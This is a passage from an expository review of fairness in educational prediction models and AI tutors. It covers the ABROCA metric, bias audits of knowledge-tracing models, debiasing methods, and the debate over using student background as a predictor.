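Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four probabilities with a neural network. The network converts a student's whole sequence of exercises and answers into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict whether the next answer will be correct. It can learn patterns that nobody specified, such as a link between early trouble with fractions and later trouble with ratios.

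But none of the numbers in the hidden state has a fixed meaning, so researchers can't look up the slip probability and check whether it suits second-language learners. Instead, they compare the predictions with students' actual next answers, separately for each group.

### Measuring accuracy for two groups

A knowledge-tracing model estimates the probability that each upcoming answer will be correct. To turn this into a yes-or-no prediction, a researcher picks a threshold, such as 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the model predicted would be correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it predicted would be correct. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other for every threshold.

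The area under this curve, or AUC, summarises accuracy as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

ABROCA, short for "absolute between-ROC area", is the area between the curves of two groups:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*x*) − ROC₂(*x*)| d*x*

Here ROC(*x*) is a group's true positive rate when its false positive rate is *x*. Subtracting one AUC from the other can hide a difference. If a model is more accurate for girls at strict thresholds and for boys at lenient ones, the two curves cross and the differences cancel out. The absolute value prevents this.

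ABROCA is also too large in small samples. Two curves drawn from limited data almost never coincide, even if the model is equally accurate for both groups, and every chance deviation adds to the area between them. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated pairs of groups with the same true AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test answers, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller than the other, or when nearly all the answers had the same outcome.

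A permutation test can show whether a result exceeds this noise. Researchers shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give an ABROCA as large as the real one. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that such a test often misses real differences. With 1,000 test answers, it detected a difference 80% of the time, the usual standard, only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For differences of 0.05 or less, even 2,000 answers were too few. Many studies in the field are no larger than this, so their failure to find bias is weak evidence of fairness.

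ABROCA also cannot detect whether a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group, because a ROC curve depends only on how the model ranks the answers within a group. If a model subtracted ten percentage points from every prediction about poorer students, the ranking would stay the same and so would ABROCA. Yet a tutor using those predictions would probably give poorer students too much practice. Finding this error requires checking calibration in each group, for example whether students with a predicted 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time.

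### An audit of four deep models

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares four deep learning models on two public datasets. DKT processes a student's answers in order, DKVMN adds a separate memory for skills, and SAKT and AKT use attention, which lets a model weight past answers differently for each new question. AKT has a difficulty value for each question, an idea from the Rasch model in test theory, while the other three models identify a question only by its skill.

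The larger dataset has 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Its measure of family income is whether a student qualifies for free school meals or the pupil premium, which is extra school funding for disadvantaged pupils in England. The smaller dataset, OULAD, has 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at the Open University. It records university coursework rather than practice with a tutor, so it is less direct evidence about tutoring.

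| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA by income, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

All four models predicted the answers of poorer Eedi students less accurately than those of other students, and the difference was statistically significant in permutation tests (*p* < 0.005). Small samples do not explain the gap, because the test set included 1,702 poorer students and 5,085 others, each with well over 100 answers. Missing income labels might have affected the result, since 71% of Eedi students had none.

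Gender made almost no difference on Eedi. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) is consistent with this. Its models abstained from the roughly 20% of predictions that were least certain, and on Eedi the abstention rate was nearly the same for girls and boys (19–22%). On OULAD, however, all four models were less accurate for women, and the difference remained statistically significant in three of them after correction for multiple tests.

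The OULAD result depends on what counts as a correct answer. OULAD marks are out of 100, and Dang and colleagues counted 70 or more as correct because about 96% of results reach the official pass mark of 40. With a cut-off of 60, the gender difference was no longer significant. Compared with 70, a cut-off of 40 gave a larger gender difference (0.032 to 0.039) and a new difference by neighbourhood deprivation.

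#### The most accurate model

AKT had the highest accuracy on Eedi and also the largest difference by income. To find out why, Dang and colleagues removed only its question difficulties and retrained it. Its AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766, and its ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018, matching the other models. The question difficulties therefore accounted for both the extra accuracy and the extra inequality. One possible reason is that richer and poorer students see different questions, but the researchers did not test this.

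AKT almost certainly predicted poorer students' answers better than the simpler models did, though the improvement was smaller than for other students. Overall AUC rose by about four points, while the difference between the income groups grew by only half a point, from 1.8 to 2.3. Dang and colleagues write that disadvantaged students "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy, which is misleading if it suggests that predictions for these students got worse. Going back to a simpler model, which the researchers list as one response to a failed audit, would then be levelling down, because it would bring the groups closer but make predictions worse for both.

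### How much a difference of 0.02 matters

On Eedi, the ABROCA for income is almost the same as the difference in AUC between income groups. This means that if one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random from the same income group, the model scores the correct one higher in about two fewer cases per hundred for poorer students than for richer ones. Dang and colleagues accept that this difference is small in absolute terms.

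The difference looks larger once the predictions become yes-or-no decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the four models departed from equalised odds by about nine percentage points on Eedi. If this gap was in the true positive rate, then for every 100 correct answers from each group, the models predicted about nine fewer for poorer students. Some of the gap is hard to avoid, because poorer students answered 52.9% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the others. A model that predicts from past answers will often give a lower probability to a student with more past mistakes, even on questions the student then gets right.

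Neither number measures how much extra practice a student would get or how much they would miss. A tutor usually ends practice at a much higher threshold than 0.5, and even accurate estimates can lead to unfair decisions about when to stop. Dang and colleagues do not claim that the differences harm students, and Borchers and Baker note that researchers understand little about what ABROCA means in practice.

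### Small on average, large for some skills

Averages over a whole course can hide much larger differences in individual skills. Dang and colleagues used AKT to calculate ABROCA separately for 195 skills on Eedi. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 from chance alone, and the highest value was 0.122, five times the overall figure. They found a significant difference in 39 skills, but treat this count as an upper limit because their test for single skills was too lenient.

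In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues had already found this pattern in an older kind of model. They studied 8,549 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor with more than 500,000 users in American schools. MATHia uses Bayesian knowledge tracing and gives students practice until it estimates that they have mastered every skill in a unit.

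The researchers compared "emerging readers" with all other students. An existing model used students' errors, repeated attempts and hint requests in MATHia's introductory unit to identify emerging readers as the quarter of each grade least likely to pass a state English exam. The group probably includes many English learners and students with learning disabilities, but it may also include students who were simply slow to get used to the software.

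Over the 50 most common skills, the model's errors were about the same size for both groups but differed in direction. In the first school year, emerging readers answered 68.7% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against an average prediction of 70.8%. Other students answered 77.6% correctly, against an average prediction of 75.2%. The model slightly overestimated emerging readers and underestimated the rest, probably because it fitted one set of parameters to both groups. A tutor relying on it would tend to give emerging readers slightly too little practice.

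For the skill "apply exponent", the model predicted success 26 percentage points less often for emerging readers. They may have found the skill harder, but the model still predicted success about 18 points less often for them when comparing answers with the same outcome, correct or wrong. For "geometric transform", the difference in predictions was under one point, but the model's AUC was only 0.512. It could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, so it had little basis for treating the groups differently.

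These results help explain why audits of Bayesian models disagree. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) found nearly equal performance across demographic groups and combinations of them. A model can pass such a test overall and still be unfair on a few skills, and the Eedi and MATHia studies suggest this is common.

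Stinar and colleagues propose treating reading as a separate skill in problems that depend on it. A wrong answer to a wordy problem could then lower the estimate for reading as well as for mathematics. This would address misread questions directly, without the tutor needing to know a student's first language or family income.

### Reweighting

Both research teams also tried to remove the differences by changing how the models were trained. Reweighting makes some answers count more than others during training. The weight for an answer from group *g* with outcome *y* is:

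*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers come from poorer students, who get 100 right, while the other students get 500 of their 800 right. A correct answer from a poorer student receives a weight of 0.2 × 0.6/0.1 = 1.2, and a wrong one receives 0.2 × 0.4/0.1 = 0.8. After weighting, both groups appear to succeed 60% of the time.

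In MATHia, reweighting changed almost nothing, either overall or for individual skills. For example, the difference in predicted success on "apply exponent" went from 26.2 to 26.3 points. On Eedi and OULAD, reweighting changed no model's ABROCA by more than about 0.001.

The formula suggests why. If a model could identify poorer students perfectly, the weights in the example would multiply the odds of success by 1.5 in every prediction about them. This would raise all those predictions without changing their order, and ABROCA depends only on the order within each group. If the model had no information about who was poor, the weights would cancel out, because correct and wrong answers each keep an average weight of 1. Reweighting can bring the groups' average predictions closer together, but it does little to make a model more accurate for the group it predicts badly.

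### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing tries to remove information about a student's group from the model. Training repeats three steps:

1. The knowledge-tracing model converts a student's history into a hidden state and predicts the next answer from it.
2. A second network, the adversary, uses the same hidden state to predict the student's group.
3. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the group better, and adjusts the knowledge-tracing model to make the adversary's predictions worse.

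The knowledge-tracing model therefore minimises its own prediction error minus *λ* times the adversary's error, where *λ* sets how strongly the second aim counts.

At *λ* = 1, the adversary did no better than guessing from group sizes alone. Even so, ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015 in every case except AKT on OULAD, where it fell from 0.019 to 0.004 while AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. A model that has lost so much accuracy gives noisy results, and the improvement was not distinguishable from chance in a paired test (*p* = 0.20). Setting *λ* to 0.1 or 0.3 preserved accuracy but made no real difference to ABROCA.

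Dang and colleagues suggest that the inequality comes from the data, for example from noisier answers or sparser records in some groups. If a student often works in a noisy room and makes more careless mistakes, leaving the student's income out of the model will not make those mistakes easier to predict.

Some evidence supports the idea about thin records. On Eedi, poorer students in the test set had answered 148 questions on average, compared with 180 for the others. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* reports that knowledge tracing is often less accurate for students with short histories, and *Towards Accurate and Fair Cognitive Diagnosis via Monotonic Data Augmentation* also names sparse data as a source of unfair estimates. But 148 answers is not a short history, so thin records are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

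### Splitting an estimate into parts

Cognitive diagnosis is closely related to knowledge tracing, but it assumes that a student's proficiency stays constant over the set of answers used to estimate it, as in a single test. Several researchers in this field have tried to separate the part of an estimate that reflects a student's knowledge from the part that comes from their background.

*Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairCD, a method that splits each student's proficiency into a "bias" part and a "fair" part. It trains the two on opposing tasks so that the fair part becomes independent of attributes such as region. The final diagnosis uses only the fair part. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) classes FairCD as an adversarial method.

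In *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce a successor, PSCRF, that keeps some of the information that correlates with background. They argue that a student's family wealth should not affect the diagnosis, but that books and a computer at home can, because they help students learn. PSCRF therefore computes two sets of features. *U*ₛ has to predict family background, while *U*ₖ has to predict home resources such as books and internet access without revealing family background. The proficiency estimate *θ* is a weighted combination of the two.

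PSCRF then computes a second estimate, *θ**, in which the student keeps their own *U*ₛ but everything else is set to the average. This shows what the model would conclude from background alone. The final estimate subtracts it:

*θ*(fair) = σ(*θ* − *βθ**)

The model learns *β*, the size of the correction, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested PSCRF on Australian and Brazilian data from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They divided students into three groups by socioeconomic status and measured how much the true positive rate varied between them. For one neural model, NCD, the variation fell from 0.043 to 0.003 in Australia and from 0.067 to 0.003 in Brazil, and AUC rose by about 0.01 in both. Across four models and two countries, PSCRF always had the lowest variation. It had a higher AUC than the unmodified model in six of the eight cases, though its extra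 data on home resources may account for this. In six of the eight cases, a model that simply received socioeconomic status as an input was more accurate than PSCRF.

The same experiments included two simpler remedies. Adversarial training, which tries to erase student background from the model, reduced the variation in four cases and increased it in the other four. Adding a direct penalty for the variation during training was more reliable. It reduced the variation in all eight cases, and AUC never fell by more than 0.003.

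The average predictions show a problem with PSCRF that AUC does not show. The table gives the share of questions that students in three wealth groups answered correctly, and the share that each version of NCD predicted they would.

| | Poor | Average | Wealthy | Gap between wealthy and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 47.4% | 54.5% | 64.3% | 17.0 points |
| NCD | 51.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 16.5 points |
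| NCD with PSCRF | 55.5% | 58.0% | 61.6% | 6.1 points |

The original NCD model overestimated all three groups by about four points, and its gap in average predictions was close to the real gap in answers, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present the original models as overestimating advantaged students. With PSCRF, NCD overestimated poor students by eight points and underestimated wealthy ones by almost three. This is partly by design, since PSCRF also penalises differences between the groups' average predictions. That moves the model towards mean parity, the requirement that a model's average prediction be equal for two groups. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) examines the drawbacks of mean parity.

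Whether the result is fairer depends on what the estimate is for. A higher estimate could help a poor student applying for an advanced class, but in a tutor it could end practice before the student has learned the skill.

FairCD and PSCRF also need a label for each student's background during training, which is difficult when most students have none, as on Eedi. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, FairWISA, that doesn't need these labels. It infers stand-in groups from the data and retrains the model to reduce unfairness between them. Yu and colleagues add that most work on fairness in education examines a single prediction at a time, whereas a tutor makes a new one after every answer.

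## Should student background be used to predict at all?

A developer can leave background variables out of a model's inputs instead of correcting the model for the effects of background. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". Students with the same record of answers then get the same prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this is fairer. Most of the debate concerns early-warning systems, which predict who will fail or drop out, but designers of AI tutors face the same choice.

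### The case for including background

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), Yu, Lee and Kizilcec argue that the models should include them. They trained two versions of a dropout model on records from a large American public university. One used 58 facts about each student, including grades, course load and four background variables: gender, financial need, minority status, and whether the student was in the first generation of their family to attend college. The other left out those four variables.

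With or without the background variables, the model correctly predicted whether residential students would drop out 83.9% of the time. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the variables and 75.6% without them, a difference that chance could explain. Differences in accuracy between groups also barely changed. The residential test had little room to show an effect, since predicting that no one would drop out would have been right 83.1% of the time.

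Adding background changed how the model ranked students by risk. First-generation residential students moved down by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, and the others moved up by 27, although first-generation students dropped out more often (17.9% compared with 13.5%). Yu and colleagues see this as a weak form of compensation for disadvantage, and reason enough to include the background variables. They add that leaving these variables out "can be construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology", which critics call racist because it helps to preserve existing inequalities.

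Moving down a risk list can help or harm a student, depending on how the list is used. First-generation students would benefit from a lower place if a university used the list to turn applicants away, but some of them may miss out on help if advisers use it to decide whom to support.

Chu, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Layer Personalized Federated Learning for Mitigating Biases in Student Predictive Analytics*, offer better evidence that background can improve accuracy. They trained a shared model on data from online courses, then adapted copies of it to groups defined by gender, continent or year of birth. If Θ stands for the shared model's parameters and *f*(*g*, Θ) for its error on group *g*, training with one layer of groups looks for the Θ that minimises:

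Σ *f*(*g*, Θ − ∇*f*(*g*, Θ)), summed over all groups *g*

The expression Θ − ∇*f*(*g*, Θ) is the shared model after one step of adjustment towards group *g*. Training therefore favours a shared model that adapts well to every group, including groups too small to have a model trained for them alone. On three datasets, the adapted models predicted course outcomes and students' answers more accurately than existing methods, and their accuracy varied less between groups.

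### The case against

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, recommend using background to check whether a model is fair, but not to make its predictions. They take seriously the objection that leaving race out is colour-blind. Suppose a school suspends Black students more often than White students for the same behaviour. A model without race might show only that suspended students tend to drop out, and staff might blame the students. But a model that uses race as a reason for its prediction could lead staff to blame the students' culture or families. In both cases, staff could overlook the school's own practices. Baker and colleagues point out that a school can leave race out of its predictions and still study racial differences in its results.

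They also object that background does little to help a school decide what to do. Knowing a student's race, unlike knowing that the student is often absent, doesn't suggest a remedy. Because homelessness and absences are correlated, a model that includes homelessness may give less weight to absences, which the school could do something about. Even if the school helps a student attend more often, the background variable stays the same and continues to affect the prediction.

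Another objection is that a model may become more accurate by learning someone's prejudice. Baker and colleagues describe an early study in which adding race improved predictions of course grades. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group received lower grades. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the instructors' bias.

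Finally, broad categories describe many of their members badly. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. Predictions based on such categories can also harm students from advantaged groups, since a wealthy student who is failing may be predicted to do well and receive no help.

Some of these objections apply less to a tutor than others. A tutor usually acts on its own predictions, so there may be no adviser for it to mislead. Software marks most answers, which keeps a teacher's prejudice out of the record, though a student who misreads a word problem is still marked wrong. The objection about atypical students applies in full. A student who knows more than others from similar homes would get unnecessary practice until enough correct answers outweighed the tutor's first guess.

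Baker and colleagues accept some uses of background as a predictive feature, mainly where the stakes are low and the student makes the final choice. For example, a tutor might use it to rank mathematics problems with different cover stories. They warn that even then, the ranking could turn slight average preferences into stereotypes. They also describe a compromise in which background is used as a fairness constraint during training but not as an input to the predictions. They call this promising but say it needs further study.

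### What four datasets show

In *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2024) used four public datasets to test how leaving out student background affects predictions. They trained models on background variables, on study records (earlier results and activity in the course), and on both. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The first two datasets are scored by the typical error in predicted scores (lower is better), and the other two by the F1 score, a measure of correct classification (higher is better).

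| Students | No information | Background only | Study records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineering students (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Portuguese secondary students (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| School students, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan (F1) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Open University students (F1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Background improved predictions in two datasets when it was the model's only input, but it barely improved them in any dataset once the model had study records. The models still used it. In the Portuguese data, background made up 26% of XGBoost's total feature importance but did not make the model more accurate.

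The researchers also deleted the background terms from linear models they had already trained, which changed the predicted result for 33% of Open University students. This shows how heavily those models relied on background. It is weaker evidence about a model trained without background from the start, which could put more weight on other variables.

Leaving background out did not remove the group gaps in predictions. The researchers divided the lowest group's rate of positive predictions by the highest group's, so 1 means parity. For Open University students with different previous qualifications, this ratio rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. In the Portuguese data, they compared average predicted grades instead, and the gap between students with different journey times to school grew, with the ratio falling from 0.87 to 0.80.

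Cohausz and colleagues still recommend leaving background out in most cases, because including it can produce different predictions for students who are otherwise alike. Other studies suggest checking each case. *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* (2022) reports that including background had only marginal effects on accuracy and fairness in Australian dropout data, and that the effect depends on how the variables relate to dropout. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (2024) reports that the effect varied with the type of model and the decision threshold in national data on American high schools.

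### Why leaving background out can fail

Cohausz and colleagues explain these results with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "causes". In the table, *A* is a background variable, *Y* is the outcome to predict, *X* is another input to the model, and *C* is a further cause. The last example is invented.

| Diagram | Example | Effect of leaving out *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: *A* → *Y* | Admissions staff prefer men to equally qualified women | The gap in predictions closes, but accuracy falls because the decisions were biased |
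| Mediator: *A* → *X* → *Y* | Poverty causes absences, which lead to dropout | Accuracy and the gap hardly change |
| Proxy: *X* ← *A* → *Y* | A postcode predicts dropout only because it reflects income | The gap remains unless the postcode goes too |
| Distorted evidence: *A* → *X* ← *C* → *Y* | Mathematical skill (*C*) determines results on a test without words (*Y*), but scores on a wordy test (*X*) also depend on first language (*A*) | Accuracy can fall and the gap can grow |

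The last diagram supports using background. Suppose the wordy test lowers second-language learners' scores by ten points, so that one of them scores 60 while a classmate with the same mathematical skill scores 70. A model without data on first language will predict that the second-language learner will also do worse on the test without words. Given that data, the model can learn to add the ten points back. Cohausz and colleagues suspect something similar in the Portuguese data. It could also explain why first-generation students moved down the American university's risk list, if their first-term records made them look more likely to leave than they were. A tutor can also solve the problem by measuring reading separately.

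Mediators, such as prior knowledge, are a more common problem for tutors. Family income affects what a student has already been taught, which affects their next answer. Baker and colleagues treat mediators as more acceptable inputs than proxies, because mediators predict the outcome in their own right and schools can often change them. By this standard, a tutor can use prior knowledge even though it differs between rich and poor students. But mediators and proxies are often hard to tell apart. For example, a record of suspensions partly reflects a student's behaviour and partly how the school treats students of that race.

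### Checking that each group gains

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes a test that does not require knowing the causal diagram. Using a group's background should make predictions for that group better, or at least no worse. To check this, developers train one model with the background variables and a generic model without them, then compare the two models' errors for each group on new data.

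Let *R*(*g*, *h*₀) be the generic model's error rate for group *g*. Let *R*(*g*, *h*(*g*)) be the error rate of the model with background, and *R*(*g*, *h*(*k*)) its error rate when it treats members of *g* as members of another group, *k*. The test has two conditions:

- *R*(*g*, *h*₀) − *R*(*g*, *h*(*g*)) ≥ 0 for every group, so no group would be better off with the generic model;
- *R*(*g*, *h*(*k*)) − *R*(*g*, *h*(*g*)) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups, so no group would be better off with another group's predictions.

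The researchers' main examples are medical. Adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea cut its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. These increases amount to about one extra mistake among the 49 young men and three among the 123 older women, though the researchers report similar effects on test data.

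An invented example shows how this can happen. Among 101 people, all the young men and older women have a condition, and none of the young women or older men do. The generic model predicts that nobody has it, which is wrong in 50 cases. Suppose a second model adds one amount to the predicted risk for being young and another for being female. Both amounts must be positive for young men and older women to be rated above older men. Young women then get both amounts, which gives them the highest predicted risk. The best version of this model is wrong in only 24 cases, but those are the 24 young women, whom the generic model classified correctly.

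The test also guards against levelling down. Suriyakumar and colleagues object that methods for equalising accuracy can work by making predictions worse for the group that the model served best. Their conditions do not allow predictions for that group to be worse than the generic model's. The conditions do not limit gaps between groups, so a model could pass even if it helped a rich group a great deal and a poor group hardly at all.

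A developer could keep a background variable unless there is significant evidence of harm, or use it only if there is significant evidence of a gain. The second rule is safer for small groups, where a real loss may go undetected. Developers of a tutor should also compare how much students learn with and without the variable, since more accurate predictions don't guarantee better teaching.

### When groups may need different lessons

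A tutor can also learn by trial which version of a lesson works best. An algorithm called a bandit gives students different versions, records who succeeds, and gradually gives the more successful version to more students. A contextual bandit also uses students' characteristics, so it can learn that different versions suit different students.

In *Getting too personal(ized)*, Li, Yee and colleagues (2023) simulated an ordinary bandit and a contextual bandit choosing between two versions of a lesson. When the same version was best for everyone, the ordinary bandit chose it about five or six percentage points more often over 250 students, after the researchers controlled for the number of student characteristics. The contextual bandit had to use more students to find out whether each characteristic mattered.

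The contextual bandit gave the worse version to a larger share of students in small groups. If a group makes up 10% of 250 students, the bandit has data on only about 25 of its members, so it takes longer to learn which version works better for them.

But a small group lost far more when it needed a different version and the algorithm ignored the characteristic that set it apart. The ordinary bandit learned what suited the majority and gave a 10% minority the right version only 15% of the time, compared with 57% for the contextual bandit. Adding four irrelevant characteristics lowered the contextual bandit's rate to just under 50%.

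Irrelevant characteristics also led to arbitrary differences in treatment. Li and colleagues compared students who differed only in characteristics that had no effect on their results. When the model included ten characteristics, the largest gap between these students' chances of getting a particular version averaged between 64 and 87 percentage points after 250 students.

The researchers then ran simulations based on real experiments in ASSISTments, an online mathematics homework system. Here the contextual bandit used each student's share of correct answers on earlier problems. In one problem set, the 38 strongest of 320 students did better with a different version from the one that was best overall. Taking past performance into account raised these students' homework completion rate by about 4.4 percentage points, while the overall rate fell by less than half a point. The researchers had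 chosen four cases where personalisation was likely to help, and the contextual bandit improved average results in three of them.

These gains came from using prior performance, which a tutor already records. To justify adding family income, a developer would need evidence that richer and poorer students with the same prior performance learn best from different lessons.

### Should background change the pace?

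A designer might expect students from disadvantaged backgrounds to learn more slowly and set the pace accordingly. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) found that students differ much less in how fast they learn than in where they start. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students across 27 datasets. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe their model, in which *p* is the chance that student *i* answers a question on skill *k* correctly after *T* earlier attempts:

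ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = (θ + θ*ᵢ* + β*ₖ*) + (δ + δ*ᵢ* + γ*ₖ*) × *T*

The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer. The first bracket is the starting point and the second is the learning rate. Each combines an overall average with adjustments for the student and the skill.

A student at the 25th percentile for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, compared with about 4 for a student at the 75th percentile. Students at the same percentiles for learning rate needed about 8 and 7 attempts. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that achievement gaps reflect differences in preparation, not in how efficiently students learn. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) found a similarly small spread in learning rates among 7,161 students, with a standard deviation of 0.0122 log odds per attempt around an average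 of 0.066.

Lee and colleagues question how much of this regularity comes from the students. Many tutors end practice on a skill once a student has mastered it, so fast learners leave shorter records. Learning also tends to slow with practice, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is usually flatter than one fitted to ten. When Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the datasets using only the first ten attempts per skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge stayed about the same.

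Differences in initial knowledge probably still matter more than differences in learning rate in early practice. In the original analysis, the middle half of students spanned 0.83 log odds in initial knowledge and 0.018 log odds per attempt in learning rate. If the range in learning rate were 118% wider, it would be about 0.039 per attempt, or 0.39 over ten attempts. That is less than half the range in initial knowledge, but still large enough that a tutor should take it into account.

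None of this evidence supports teaching disadvantaged groups more slowly. If students learn at nearly the same rate, the averages for rich and poor students must also be close. Lee and colleagues suggest that individual rates vary more, but this does not show that they vary with family income. Even if rates do vary more, a tutor can estimate each student's rate from that student's answers.

Background is most informative before a student has answered anything. One study that Cohausz and colleagues review found that demographic data mattered more when there were few past results. A tutor could ask a few diagnostic questions instead, which would take some time but would measure what the student knows. In the earlier example, one student had to answer an extra question because the tutor used family background to set a lower starting estimate. That is a minor burden for one skill, but a tutor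 that did the same for every skill would give some students a longer course because of their background.

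## Writing a background variable as a constraint

A developer who leaves family income out of a tutor's predictions can still use it to limit what the tutor does. Such a limit has a standard mathematical form. Let *π* be a tutoring policy, *L*(*π*) the average learning it produces across all students, and *G*(*π*) a quantity that compares groups, such as the difference between richer and poorer students in average mastery at the end of a course. The developer then has to solve this problem:

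maximise *L*(*π*) subject to *G*(*π*) ≤ *c*

The number *c* is the largest difference the developer will accept. For a learner model, the developer minimises prediction error instead of maximising learning. In both cases, someone has to choose the comparison and the value of *c*. Liu and colleagues proposed using context variables as "ethical constraints" but did not choose either one.

Someone also has to define learning. Maghsudi, Lan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Personalized Education in the AI Era* that the material that best prepares a student for tomorrow's midterm may not be the best for the final course grade. A fairness constraint cannot make up for a poor definition, since a tutor could raise midterm scores equally in both groups and leave both having learned little by the end of the year.

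### Putting a price on violations

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, developed a general way to solve the problem for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. They fold the constraint into the quantity to minimise, using a multiplier *λ* that acts as a price:

total cost = prediction error + *λ* × (*G* − *c*)

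If *λ* is zero, the group difference has no effect on which model is chosen. As *λ* rises, a model that exceeds the limit eventually scores worse than a less accurate model that stays within it.

Nobody knows the right penalty weight for each constraint in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find the weights through a game between two players. One player picks the model with the lowest total loss under the current weights. The other raises the weight on any constraint that this model violates. They repeat these moves until neither could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice.

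The first player's move is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. This is the "reduction" in the paper's title, and it lets developers use existing training software that accepts weighted examples. Suppose two groups are the same size, every wrong prediction has a penalty of 1, and the constraint is demographic parity. At some point in the game, the constraint might add 0.1 to the penalty for declaring mastery in group A and subtract 0.1 in group B. For a student in A with probability *p* of mastery, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*) + 0.1 for declaring mastery and *p* for withholding it. These are equal at *p* = 0.55. A model that knows each student's group would therefore declare mastery above 0.55 in group A and above 0.45 in group B, instead of above 0.50 in both.

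The method works for demographic parity, equalised odds and other limits on group averages. It does not work for calibration, because calibration compares students who received the same prediction, and the model determines which students those are. *Fair Regression* (2019) extends the approach from yes-or-no decisions to predictions on a continuous scale, such as a probability of mastery.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, none of them from a tutor. The one closest to education was used to predict which American law students would pass the bar exam. Almost all the methods they compared greatly reduced the group differences with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose noticeably on the Dutch census data.

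A tutor using this method could make different decisions for two students with identical records, because the method returns a mixture of models and picks one at random for each prediction. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a grid search over penalty weights that gives a single fixed model, but it is practical only with very few groups. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The possible violation of the constraint among new students typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size in the training data, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000.

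### During training or while the tutor runs

The reduction needs each student's background during training but not afterwards. A school could therefore use a tutor trained this way without giving it data on which students are poor. An audit needs background only to compare results. Separate thresholds for each group, by contrast, require the student's group as an input to every decision.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that using background only in training can have odd effects. A model that has to equalise results between groups without taking group membership as an input must rely on proxies. In their simulated hiring data, past employers had considered only work experience, and women had less of it on average. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without sex as an input did so by favouring long hair.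 It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men with less experience.

They found the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Training with a constraint then changed the outcome for 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection. Five of them were women whose other details resembled those of male applicants.

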